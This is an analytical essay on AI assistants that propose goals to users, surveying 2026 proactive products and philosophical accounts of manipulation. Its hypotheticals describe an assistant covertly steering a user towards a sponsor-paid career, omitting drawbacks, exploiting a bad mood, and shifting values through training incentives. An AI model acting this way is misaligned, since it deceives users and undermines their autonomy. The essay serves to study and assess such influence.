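# When AI Systems Suggest Goals to Users: Telling Ideation from Influence

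## What counts as a goal suggestion from an AI system

A goal suggestion is any output of an AI assistant that proposes an outcome or a requirement the user had not stated. AI assistants take requests in ordinary language and, increasingly, carry out tasks for users. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) quotes a definition by Gabriel and colleagues in which an assistant plans and executes actions for a user, within what that user expects. Today's assistants run on language models, which have learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next words. They can therefore write replies, plans and whole drafts, some of which propose goals.

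Three invented cases illustrate the range. A doctoral student in soil science asks an assistant for ten project ideas and picks the seventh. A novelist asks for help with a slow chapter, gets a page in which the heroine's brother turns out to be the informer, likes it, and rebuilds the book around it. A parent opens a phone on Sunday evening to find a plan from an assistant for the coming week, with two runs and a long-postponed call to a friend. The student asked for ideas, the novelist asked for much less than the assistant gave, and the parent didn't ask for anything.

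### Goals, requirements and means

A goal is an outcome a person means to bring about, together with the requirements it should meet. For example, a student might want to write a thesis chapter that takes less than a year and uses equipment the laboratory already owns. Requirements deserve as much attention as outcomes, because an assistant can greatly change what a person does by changing only the requirements. If it suggests that the chapter should also suit a journal with a wide readership, and the student agrees, the student will still want a chapter but will turn down projects that seemed fine before.

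Suggesting a means is different from suggesting a goal. If a student has already decided to measure how drought changes the bacteria in farm soil, advice on which sequencing method to use does not change that decision. A practical check is to list the user's intended outcome and requirements as they were before the suggestion and after the user accepted it. If the two lists match, the suggestion was about means.

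The check works less well over time. Someone might accept a proposal to enter a half marathon as a way to get fitter. Three months later, the same person is training through an injury to hit a finishing time. The race has become a goal in itself, although nobody proposed it as one.

The word "stated" in the definition also needs some care, because an assistant has access only to what people type, click or let it read, and a person can hold a goal for years without mentioning it. In *Google tests proactive AI guidance app*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes Gozde Oznur, a Google product manager who received an email confirming a delivery of puppy treats. Google's Dreambeams app then produced tips on using the treats for training. Those tips are about means if the owner bought the treats to train the dog, but the same tips suggest a new goal if the owner bought them only because the dog likes them.

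The definition deliberately includes some proposals that only restate what people already wanted. A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, which researchers infer from what people say or choose. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that follows from interacting with a system. A goal suggestion may cause a shift or put an existing preference into words, and it takes separate evidence to tell which happened.

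### The forms a suggestion takes

A list that the user requests is the easiest form of goal suggestion to recognise. A student who asks for ten project ideas knows that they are proposals and expects to reject nine of them. But the assistant still sets the choice architecture, which is the order, number, wording and default of the options. A student who sees ten ideas with the cheapest first faces a different choice from one who sees three ideas and a recommendation.

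Clarifying questions can suggest goals even when they seem neutral. "When do you want to finish?" introduces a deadline. "Is this for a journal or for a grant application?" excludes the possibility that the user only wanted to understand the subject. Such questions can also be the most useful thing an assistant produces, since people often find out what they want by having to answer. Newer products ask them as part of their normal operation. Fried (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* that a dot, OpenAI's name for its personal agent, can contact its user when it needs more detail to complete a task.

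An AI system can also suggest a goal by offering a next step when a task is done or nearly done. For example, an assistant that has just tidied a spreadsheet of household spending might offer to draw up a savings plan. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, a dot can either suggest next steps or complete them. A user can decline a suggested step before it happens, but has to decide whether to undo a completed one.

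An AI system's draft can contain goals that the user never stated, and these are probably the hardest suggestions to notice. For example, a job applicant asks for a cover letter and receives one that declares an ambition to lead a team. Nothing in the letter marks that sentence as a proposal. If the applicant sends it unchanged, they may have to defend in an interview an ambition that began as a stock phrase. Schiller and colleagues point out that making a text or a picture used to require a great many choices, some deliberate and some automatic, and that generative tools have greatly reduced them. A goal can enter through any choice the user no longer makes.

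Users usually choose the topic and timing of an exchange with an assistant, but in an unprompted proposal the assistant chooses both. Suppose an assistant finds a child's birthday in the family calendar and offers to order a cake. Many parents would have bought a cake anyway, but the message turns a loose intention into a purchase to approve now, and it leaves out the option of baking one at home. The user also cannot see why the assistant sent this message instead of others it could have sent.

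### The proactive assistants of 2026

A proactive assistant makes suggestions or acts without waiting for a request each time. Several companies released one in 2026. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) suggests that this feature matters to them partly because many people do not know where to begin with an assistant, which Siegler calls the "blank page" problem. Siegler also thinks that a person who can ask for anything may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. An assistant that opens with a proposal helps with both problems. Siegler adds that such messages also keep people using the service after they have tried the one idea they came with, so the same message can help a user think of something to do and help the company keep a customer.

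Meta launched Muse, an AI agent, for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. It is available through its own app or WhatsApp, and most of its functions are free. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that a chatbot can help word a reply to an email, while an agent could in theory read the email, work out an answer and send it. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that the agent "turns long-term goals into action plans" and can make suggestions unprompted, drawing on details a person mentioned only once. For instance, it can propose a menu for a dinner party or turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

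Ortutay gives a yearlong exercise plan as an example of the larger tasks. The user supplies the outcome, and the plan sets how often to train, how hard and by what date, which are all requirements the user may not have stated. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a household example in an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on in August. It involves an agent that plans recipes for him and a daughter to bake together each weekend and orders the ingredients. The daughter loves baking, but making a new recipe every weekend, with the ingredients already ordered, is a further commitment. In another household, that commitment could as easily come from the agent as from the parent.

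Muse is the only product in this group with a widely reported user count. Wang (2026), in *AI个人助理应该多主动？*, a Chinese magazine column on how proactive personal assistants should be, cites Zuckerberg's statement on Meta's October earnings call that Muse reached 10 million users in a little over 40 days. Wang considers this small for a consumer internet product, since Meta's Threads gained 30 million on its first day in 2023. The figure measures Muse's reach, but not how many users took up a goal that Muse proposed.

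OpenAI introduced dots on September 29, at first for Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. In Fried's account, users give a dot a goal and set limits on what it may do alone, and it then works in the background on its own cloud computer. The goals in this account come from the user. By December 2, when OpenAI extended dots to its Plus plan worldwide, its emphasis had shifted. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), who had been sceptical about agents, describes setting up a dot more or less at random and then getting notifications about things it had flagged, without typing anything further. Ortiz found the notifications amazing. This is one journalist's experience of how useful a dot was, and it doesn't show whether anyone's goals changed.

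Most of OpenAI's examples serve aims that nearly everybody has. A dot notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starts a refund request once the user approves. In an example that goes further, the dot helps build a website and launch video for a side business, then keeps looking for leads as the business grows. If the user wanted only a small sideline, continuing to find leads amounts to suggesting that they expand it.

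An AI system can also change users' goals without suggesting any. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, predicts that bold projects people had lacked the time or support for will start to look achievable. If that is right, some users will take on new goals because those goals have become easier to pursue. This falls outside the definition of a goal suggestion, but anyone who measures an assistant's effect on what people pursue will also capture this change, and may mistake it for the effect of the assistant's proposals.

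Google has two products of this kind. CC began in late 2025 as a daily briefing for one person (Oberoi, 2026, *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern*). Google relaunched it for households on September 17, 2026. Up to six people can now share information with it, and it handles their calendars, tasks, reminders, shopping lists and meal plans. Its stated purpose is to reduce the time spent on logistics (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*), which sounds like a matter of means. But a meal plan with less meat may suit the person who asked for it and surprise the other five, for whom it is a goal suggestion.

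Dreambeans comes closest to suggesting goals as its main function. With the user's permission, it combines information from Gmail, Calendar, Photos, YouTube and Search history into a short daily set of stories "designed to spark new ideas" (Google, *Meet Dreambeans, an app that connects you with what matters*). Google introduced the app in June 2026 and opened it to all US accounts in September (Google, *Dreambeans*, 2026). Google Labs' *Dreambeans* page now lists India too, for users aged 18 and over.

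Dreambeans resembles an older technology, the recommender system, which ranks items such as videos or products by predicting how a particular person will respond to them. A recommender system picks from an existing catalogue, whereas a language model can write a proposal that only one person will ever see, which makes it harder for outsiders to check what people are receiving. Developers can tune both with reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a program's outputs and makes the program more likely to produce the kind that scored well. The goals a person hears about can then depend on which outputs score well, and on whether the company earns money from shopping or advertising when a suggestion succeeds.

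All of these companies stress user control, and they do provide it. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and people choose which apps it can reach. But these approvals govern actions, and the assistant has already made its suggestion by the time a parent decides whether to approve the order for a birthday cake. Schiller and colleagues report that Gabriel and colleagues want an assistant to avoid surprising its user and to ask permission before it acts for the user in a new way. This is a sensible rule for actions, but it helps less with proposals, which are seldom worth making if the user already expects them.

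### Why "ideation or influence" is the wrong choice

Every suggestion that someone takes up has influenced that person, so a product like Dreambeans can't give people ideas they use without also influencing them. The soil science student is now working on a project that an assistant suggested. Perhaps the student would have thought of it a month later without help, but even then the assistant changed when the idea came and how it was worded. Suggestions that people reject can have effects too. A novelist who rejects three plot twists may learn from doing so what the book is about.

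Influencing someone's goals is not bad in itself. Thesis supervisors and editors do it as part of their job, and a supervisor who never changed what a student wanted to work on would be a poor one. A few more terms are useful for deciding which influence is acceptable.

Ideation is help that widens or clarifies the options a person considers and lets them choose. Steering means systematically moving a person towards particular goals, whether by design or as a side effect. The two can occur together, as when a list of project ideas widens the options of every student who reads it but still leads several hundred of them to the same fashionable topic. Steering can also be welcome, as when someone asks for an exercise plan and hopes to be held to it. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding itself, bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting a weakness, and accounts differ on which of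 these is essential. Legitimate influence is influence that passes a stated test.

Whether a person asked for a suggestion is one relevant fact among several, but it is not enough to judge a suggestion by, because it is a poor guide to how far the person's goals move. It is relevant because an interruption takes up attention even when it is kindly meant, and the parent with the weekly plan never agreed to have those evenings filled. However, the novelist asked for help and came away with a different book, and the unrequested warning about an internet bill moves its reader towards nothing the reader would dispute.

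Anyone making that judgement does best to choose a test before looking at the product, because it is easy to find a test that a product one likes will pass. Possible tests include openness, respect for reasoning, and informed endorsement, which is a person's approval given with knowledge of the relevant facts. Endorsement can be hard to interpret because a change in a person's goals may itself lead them to approve of the change. The evaluator therefore also has to decide whether to rely on the person's view before the suggestion, after it, or with full information.

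With those two matters settled, it makes sense to trace who introduced the goal in a conversation. This doesn't show how much difference the assistant made. Measuring that requires a baseline, which is what the person would have wanted or done without the system, or if its suggestions had been random. Effects on individuals and populations need separate measurements, because a suggestion that is good for each student can be bad for a field if everyone receives it. The next topic is the causes of these effects, which include what developers train the system to do and what the company is paid for. Knowing the causes helps predict the direction of an assistant's influence where nobody has measured it. Design and audit come last because designers need to know what standard to meet.

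Much of the evidence for these steps comes from research on persuasion, which is communication intended to change what people believe, want or do, whether through sound argument or pressure. Most of that research measures opinions and purchases, and only a few experiments measure goals. A finding about opinions needs further argument before it applies to goals, because people can change an opinion in ten minutes without giving anything up, while a goal such as the student's takes a year to pursue.

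## Choosing a test for legitimate influence

Philosophers have written far more about manipulation than about legitimate influence, so most available tests are definitions of manipulation, and a suggestion passes if it falls outside the definition. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons, and with coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether everything in between is manipulation. Goal suggestions often fall in between, because an assistant can rarely coerce a user, and its wording and timing influence the user beyond the reasons it gives.

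This section applies all the tests to one invented case. A hotel receptionist whose employer has cut her hours asks an AI assistant to improve her CV. In earlier conversations she described the months she spent caring for her father after his stroke, and how useful she felt. The assistant edits the CV and adds that she might consider retraining as a nurse. It mentions the steady demand for nurses, several years of study on little income, and night shifts. As described, the suggestion looks harmless, and any test that rules it out is probably too strict. The tests start to give different results when some of the facts change, for instance if a nursing college pays the assistant's maker for every applicant.

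### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Its argument starts with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work later in the summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out late and commissions will rise, or she can offer overtime pay. Either way, the staff can see what she is doing and make up their own minds. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them, but they still understand why they comply. Manipulated people don't understand why they decided as they did, and Susser and colleagues think that is why they feel like puppets when they discover the manipulation.

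On this view, it doesn't matter whether the influence leads to a good decision. Suppose your friends know that you love martinis and shouldn't drink, and they parade martinis in front of you. Susser and colleagues say they have tempted you but not manipulated you, because you could take their behaviour into account. Now suppose other friends secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober. These friends have manipulated you, even though you agree that staying sober was better.

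The plain nursing suggestion passes, since the receptionist can see that the assistant is proposing a career and roughly why. If a college is paying for it and nobody tells her, the suggestion fails, however well nursing would suit her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an experimental study of an interface that exposes manipulation, similarly defines manipulation as an AI system covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

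The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to define, since a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets surely needn't explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues reply that people can act on reliable assumptions, and smokers can guess why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink, the influence would be hidden. Similarly, the receptionist needs to know about the college's money, but not how a language model computes its answer. Susser and colleagues' argument is weaker for new products, because people have had little time to form reliable assumptions about them.

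The best counterexamples are cases of open manipulation. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* describes Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has not planned to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly what the marketers are doing and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Susser and colleagues answer such cases by saying that an open influence is coercion if you can't resist it, and that if you can resist but don't, bad reasons have persuaded you. Neither description fits Zaire well. Nobody has threatened her or removed an option, and the advertisements seem to work more by repetition than by giving her any reason.

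Klenk also argues that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it. Whether a car salesman is manipulating people would then depend on how alert his customers are, and the obvious remedy would be to educate customers instead of restraining salesmen. This is less of a problem for an assessor, because Susser and colleagues recommend examining "manipulative practices", which are strategies that one should reasonably expect to manipulate people, whether or not a particular person notices.

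### Leading a person astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) looks at the direction in which an influencer tries to move someone. Noggle pictures belief, desire and emotion as levers with ideal settings. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the relevant ones, their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried about layoffs at work. During an argument about where to spend the holidays, her partner Jack reminds her of them so that she'll be too anxious to stand her ground. Jack doesn't lie, but he makes her focus on a fact that is irrelevant to the argument.

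Noggle defines the ideal settings as those the influencer believes are ideal for the other person, and gives two reasons. First, this makes manipulation parallel to lying, since you lie when you say something you believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. Second, it means people can always tell whether they are acting manipulatively, which they must be able to do if there is to be a rule against it. The critique *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's account with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy and rationality.

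A human careers adviser who played on the receptionist's feelings about her father to make her enrol in nursing would be manipulating her if the adviser thought she would hate it. An adviser who believed nursing suited her could say the same words without manipulating her. Noggle accepts this consequence, and counts it as moral persuasion when a speaker describes starving children vividly so that a listener feels as sad as the speaker thinks proper. Similarly, a therapist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own beliefs is giving treatment.

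An AI system may not have a view of what is ideal for the receptionist, and its developers don't know of her. A mismatch between the system's records and its recommendation can serve as a rough substitute for insincerity. If nursing is rated a poor match for her in those records and the system recommends it anyway, something other than her interests is producing the recommendation.

The hardest case for Noggle's account is the sincere fanatic, such as a racist who stirs up racial fear and thinks the fear is justified. On this account, he doesn't manipulate anyone. Noggle fairly replies that such a person may be doing something worse than manipulating, but this means influence can pass the test and still be illegitimate. A developer who sincerely believed that everyone should work in health care could use guilt on millions of people and still pass the test.

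### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who wants another person to do, think or feel something and picks a method without regard to whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. Klenk first called this careless influence, then renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because many manipulators plan carefully. For example, a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she expects this to win her the election is manipulative on this account, because she would switch to any method that worked better.

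Klenk's account doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions, because a design can have a function that nobody consciously chose. For example, YouTube's system for picking the next video has the function of keeping people watching, and it selects videos regardless of whether viewers have any reason to watch them.

The same nursing suggestion, word for word, can therefore pass if the assistant produced it because it sets out considerations relevant to the receptionist's decision, but fail if the assistant produced it because messages about changing career get more replies, even if she is grateful for it. An assessor can't discover the assistant's reason from the transcript alone. Klenk proposes comparing the method the influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if it had aimed to reveal reasons. For example, an assessor could instruct the same model only to set out the receptionist's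 reasons for and against nursing, and see how much the original message differs.

The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Under it, parents who use whatever method works to get a small child into a coat are manipulating the child. Klenk accepts this and adds that manipulation is often permissible, so an assessor who has found indifference still has to show that it was wrong in this case. Klenk also admits that the account risks classing far too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

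### Exploiting weaknesses in reasoning

Many people first think of manipulation as getting around a person's reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between two ways of doing this. Reason-bypassing influence operates outside a person's awareness, while reason-countering influence stirs up emotions or desires that the person notices but that go against their considered judgement.

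Susser and colleagues describe a real example from Uber's app. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message that they were $10 away from making $330. The figure was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a target, so a driver who had meant to go home now had a new goal.

The plain nursing suggestion doesn't exploit any weakness. It would if the assistant waited for an evening when a hotel guest had shouted at the receptionist, and then dwelt on what she would lose by not applying this week. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, and she would be too upset to correct for that.

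El-Sayed and colleagues apply this idea to AI systems by defining rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs. Both kinds are likely to convince users to form, reinforce or change behaviours, beliefs or preferences, so the definitions cover goals as well as opinions. Rationally persuasive outputs do this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs do it by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the user's decision-making. Because the definitions depend on likely effects, the assessor doesn't have to prove that anyone intended them.

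The two kinds mix in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge. A fitness coach may cite good evidence that exercise improves health and also shame clients about their bodies. El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome, and honest persuasion can have bad outcomes. If the receptionist has an old back injury that she never mentioned, a rational case for nursing may lead her into a job she can't do.

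There are counterexamples on both sides. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) mention graphic pictures of the dangers of texting while driving, which affect people without giving them new information yet don't seem clearly manipulative. Klenk's politician, on the other hand, manipulates voters whose reasoning is working well. In Sunstein's version of the test, influence is manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" involves an unstated value judgement. They are right, though an assessor may prefer to make that judgement openly by deciding how much reflection a choice deserves, with much more for a three-year course than for a film.

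### Making people better off as judged by themselves

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler judge influence by its results. They coined the term "nudge" for a feature of the choice architecture that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and whatever it puts there will sell better. Because some arrangement is unavoidable, they argue that the people in charge should choose the one that makes choosers better off, as judged by the choosers themselves. This standard is meant to stop the people in charge from deciding by their own tastes.

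The nursing suggestion is legitimate by this standard if the receptionist would judge herself better off for having received it. The standard is attractive because it leaves the judgment to her. It also fits cases where people already have a settled aim, such as eating less sugar, but keep failing to act on it.

However, she has no settled aim about nursing, as is typical with goal suggestions. Before the suggestion, she might have said that hospitals depress her. After three years of training, she may be glad she went, partly because training has changed what she cares about. It is unclear which of these judgements should count, and the assistant has to guess her judgement from a few conversations. The standard also does not restrict the means. If the assistant exaggerated nurses' pay and she ended up happy, she would be better off by her own judgement, but the assistant would still have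 deceived her. The secretly placed articles about alcohol are a good counterexample because the drinker approves of the result but may still resent the method.

Sunstein considers manipulation separately from welfare, but allows that welfare might justify manipulation in extreme circumstances, such as rescuing a kidnapping victim. A career suggestion is nowhere near that kind of emergency, so its good results cannot excuse manipulation.

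### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues asked whether an AI system could manipulate people without its designers intending it. They break manipulation into four elements and examine how one might measure each. They don't combine the four into a single definition because they see problems with including any of them.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the system's reward during training. Carroll and colleagues find incentives using causal influence diagrams, which show the system's decisions, the relevant facts about the world and the reward, with arrows for what affects what. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through some feature of a person, the system has an incentive to change that feature. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for months of continued use, and people who are changing career use it more. Then a path runs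 from the nursing suggestion through the receptionist's ambitions to the reward. If the reward is instead based only on a rating of the edited CV, no path runs through her ambitions unless changing them would affect the rating. A system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover it.

In this technical sense, a system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. It doesn't need a human-like mind. The intent criterion is meant to exclude accidental influence, such as a single stray remark. One sign of intent would be that the system adapts to keep its influence. For example, when the receptionist rejects nursing because of the pay, the assistant might bring up her father, then the shortage of nurses, and then her age.

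Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, a view close to that of Susser and colleagues. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation, but one that can backfire. That seems about right given cases like Zaire's.

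Judging whether a system has harmed someone requires a baseline. The person's initial state is a poor one, because people change anyway, often for the better. Carroll and colleagues prefer to estimate how people would have changed without the system, but they point out that this also involves value judgements. Without an assistant, the receptionist might have asked a careers adviser, used a rival product or stayed where she was, and the suggestion could look harmful compared with one of these alternatives and helpful compared with another.

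Carroll and colleagues argue against counting all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, which some writers do to avoid the problem of harm. A system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises, for example, has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't. They add that people can meaningfully consent to influence. A receptionist who asks an assistant to push her towards a better career has agreed to some pressure, but not to influence from a sponsor she doesn't know about.

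### Autonomy as competence and authenticity

All of these tests are easiest to apply to a particular act of influence. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) also consider what happens to people who work with AI systems for a long time. They divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgements and act on them, and authenticity, which means that a person's values and motives are their own. Philosophers disagree about when a change of values is authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose the modest condition that people should be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are.

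They argue that relying on AI support can violate this condition. Their main evidence on awareness is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, in which people used a biased writing assistant to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants' posts tended to follow the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30% when it didn't. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased system for classifying medical images kept making its errors in a later task without it. These results concern opinions and errors of judgement, and the second study tested only one later task. It is plausible that such shifts add up over the years to different values, but neither study tested this.

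The most worrying version of the nursing case, if true, involves no suggestion. For a year the assistant helps the receptionist with emails, budgets and applications, and its wording consistently treats caring professions as more admirable than hotel work. One day she decides, apparently unprompted, to become a nurse. Buijsman and colleagues consider this kind of change harder to repair than a single manipulated act. Removing the AI system may restore a person's competence, but people whose values have changed no longer have their old values to check the new ones against, and may resist going back.

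Everyone acquires values, such as ideas about respectable work, from their parents and home town, usually without noticing. A test that requires people to notice an influence would therefore rule out ordinary upbringing, while one that requires only that they could notice it in principle would allow nearly every influence.

Manipulation alone also doesn't establish a loss of autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so showing a loss of autonomy takes empirical evidence. One might look for a loss of control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. A receptionist who gets into nursing college with an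 assistant's help has become better at achieving goals. But if she can no longer reconsider her career without consulting it, she has lost some control over which goals she has.

### Three cases that divide the tests

Suppose a clear notice discloses the college's payment, and the receptionist reads it but is still drawn towards nursing. Susser and colleagues would say that the influence is no longer hidden and she can weigh it. Klenk would say the notice makes no difference if the assistant still chose its words for their effect on applications. Noggle would count even open temptation as manipulative if the influencer believed the receptionist had better reasons to refuse. Disclosure is worth having, but Zaire's case suggests that knowing about an influence isn't always enough to resist it.

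True information can also mislead through selection. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of them real. An assistant could do the same by describing the demand for nurses and leaving out the night shifts. Noggle's account handles this best because it counts deliberately omitting a relevant fact as manipulation, as when a charity doesn't mention how much of each donation goes on overheads. El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions are less clear here, because each statement is a relevant fact and the assessor would have to show that together they misrepresent nursing.

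No answer can include everything about a career, so an omission alone proves little. Asking the same assistant about hotel management is a useful check. If it mentions drawbacks for hotel management but not for nursing, its selection of facts favours nursing.

The tests differ most over influence that nobody intended. Suppose a model recommends nursing unusually often because its training text is full of praise for nurses. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence, and Noggle requires an intention to lead astray, so neither account would class this as manipulation. Klenk would only if the tendency had some function, such as keeping users engaged. El-Sayed and colleagues look at likely effects, and Buijsman and colleagues ask whether users could become aware of the change. Tests that depend on intention leave out too much for AI systems. A tendency to recommend nursing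 to people it doesn't suit is steering, and it needs correcting whether or not it counts as manipulation.

### Teachers and mentors shape aims too

Influencing someone's goals is not wrong in itself, since people have always got their goals from others. A nurse who tells a hospital porter that he has a gift for the work may change his life without giving a balanced account of the profession. Someone might object that if this is acceptable, it seems odd to demand more of an assistant, but an assistant differs from a mentor in several respects.

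One difference between a teacher and an AI model is scale. A teacher's enthusiasm reaches a few dozen pupils a year, who also hear from other teachers with other enthusiasms. A single model can advise millions of people. If its career advice slightly favours nursing, it does so for all of them, and they may also take its advice on many other subjects.

Personal data also matters. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance reveals people's weaknesses and that online platforms can adapt to each user's. A good mentor also knows a pupil's weaknesses, but the pupil knows the mentor in return, can ask others about the mentor, and usually has some idea of what the mentor stands to gain. The receptionist has told the assistant about her father's stroke but knows almost nothing about how it uses that information.

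El-Sayed and colleagues add that an AI system can adjust its approach with every reply, that long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these conversations. A private tutor could also adjust with every reply and persuade gradually, but not with millions of pupils at once. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another.

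Stricter standards can hurt the many people who have no mentor. The porter was lucky to have his colleague, but the receptionist may have nobody else to tell her that she would make a good nurse. Human mentors can also have their own interests, like a supervisor who needs more help in the laboratory. It therefore makes sense to hold assistants to a higher standard on hidden interests and one-sided information, where their scale and knowledge of the user do the most damage, but still let them suggest ambitious goals.

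### Questions for an assessor

None of the tests is adequate alone. For a commercial assistant, Klenk's is a good place to start, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions and disclosure doesn't automatically satisfy it. But it also rules out some legitimate influence, so a suggestion that fails it should go through the other tests before a verdict.

1. Why did the system make this suggestion, in these words and at this moment? If the answer is only that it gets results, it fails Klenk's test. It may pass Susser and colleagues' test if the user can see what is going on.
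2. Could an ordinary user work out who benefits? For Susser and colleagues a hidden beneficiary is close to decisive. Thaler and Sunstein's standard could still approve the suggestion if the user ends up better off.
3. Does anything in the system's own information indicate that the goal is wrong for this user? This is the nearest equivalent to Noggle's test of sincerity. El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions can condemn a suggestion even when the answer is no.
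4. Which relevant facts are missing, and does the system leave out similar facts about rival goals? Noggle condemns only deliberate omission, whereas for El-Sayed and colleagues it is enough that the result misrepresents the choice.
5. Does the suggestion depend on a bad mood, a fear of loss or an arbitrary target? El-Sayed and colleagues would count exploiting these as manipulation. Noggle would allow a sincere appeal to emotion, and Susser and colleagues an open one.
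6. Would the user approve of the goal, and of how they came by it? Thaler and Sunstein's standard concerns whether people judge themselves better off. The drinker in Susser and colleagues' example could approve of the goal and object to the method.
7. Could the user notice that their aims have changed, and drop the new goal without the system's help? Buijsman and colleagues' account makes the first part essential even if nobody intended the change, and Chin and colleagues' definition of control supports the second. Noggle's test covers neither.

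## Deciding whose judgement counts when a person's goals change

Several tests for legitimate influence depend on whether a person approves of a goal, or of how they came by it. But a successful suggestion can create the preference that later leads the person to approve of it. If the hotel receptionist retrains as a nurse and is glad she did, we can't tell from her approval whether the assistant pointed her to work she was always going to love or wore her down until she loved it.

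Her earlier dislike of hospitals isn't a safe guide either, since she had never worked on a ward. Philosophers have argued about such conflicts for decades, usually without considering an adviser, and computer scientists have more recently built models that include one. Both groups mostly use arguments and invented cases, which help an evaluator see what needs to be decided but don't measure how real people's goals change.

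### Past and future selves

Derek Parfit wanted above all to be a poet between the ages of 7 and 24. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asks whether that gives him any reason to write poems now that he no longer wants to. Some desires apply only while they last. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, may want to do so only if they still feel like it then. But the young Parfit wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else, and he stopped wanting to write poetry without deciding that it mattered any less. He thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to try.

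Parfit uses the case to argue against the theory that a rational person gives equal weight to all their desires, no matter when they have them. If people may ignore a desire because it is past, it is hard to explain why they must give full weight to a desire they don't have yet. By this reasoning, the receptionist's predicted gratitude doesn't automatically give her a reason to retrain today.

Parfit treats desires that depend on values as a separate case. If someone loses a desire because they have changed their view of what is worth wanting, they can usually ignore the old desire, unless they regard the change as a corruption. For future changes, Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit says that if the man now thinks those future values are worthless,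 it would be irrational to give them the same weight as his present ones. A person who expects to grow wiser should defer to their later views, but judgement can also decline. Parfit remarks that many poets make worse and worse selections in successive editions of their *Selected Poems*. An evaluator therefore can't tell which opinion is better just from knowing which came later.

Some changes are also hard to assess in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have imagined and changes their core preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives tasting durian, which other people's descriptions can't prepare you for, as an example of the first condition, and becoming a parent as an example of both. Falling in love for the first time, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative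 Experience*, also meets both. Paul argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have such an experience by comparing how good each option would be for them, because they don't know what the new life would be like and living it would change how they value it.

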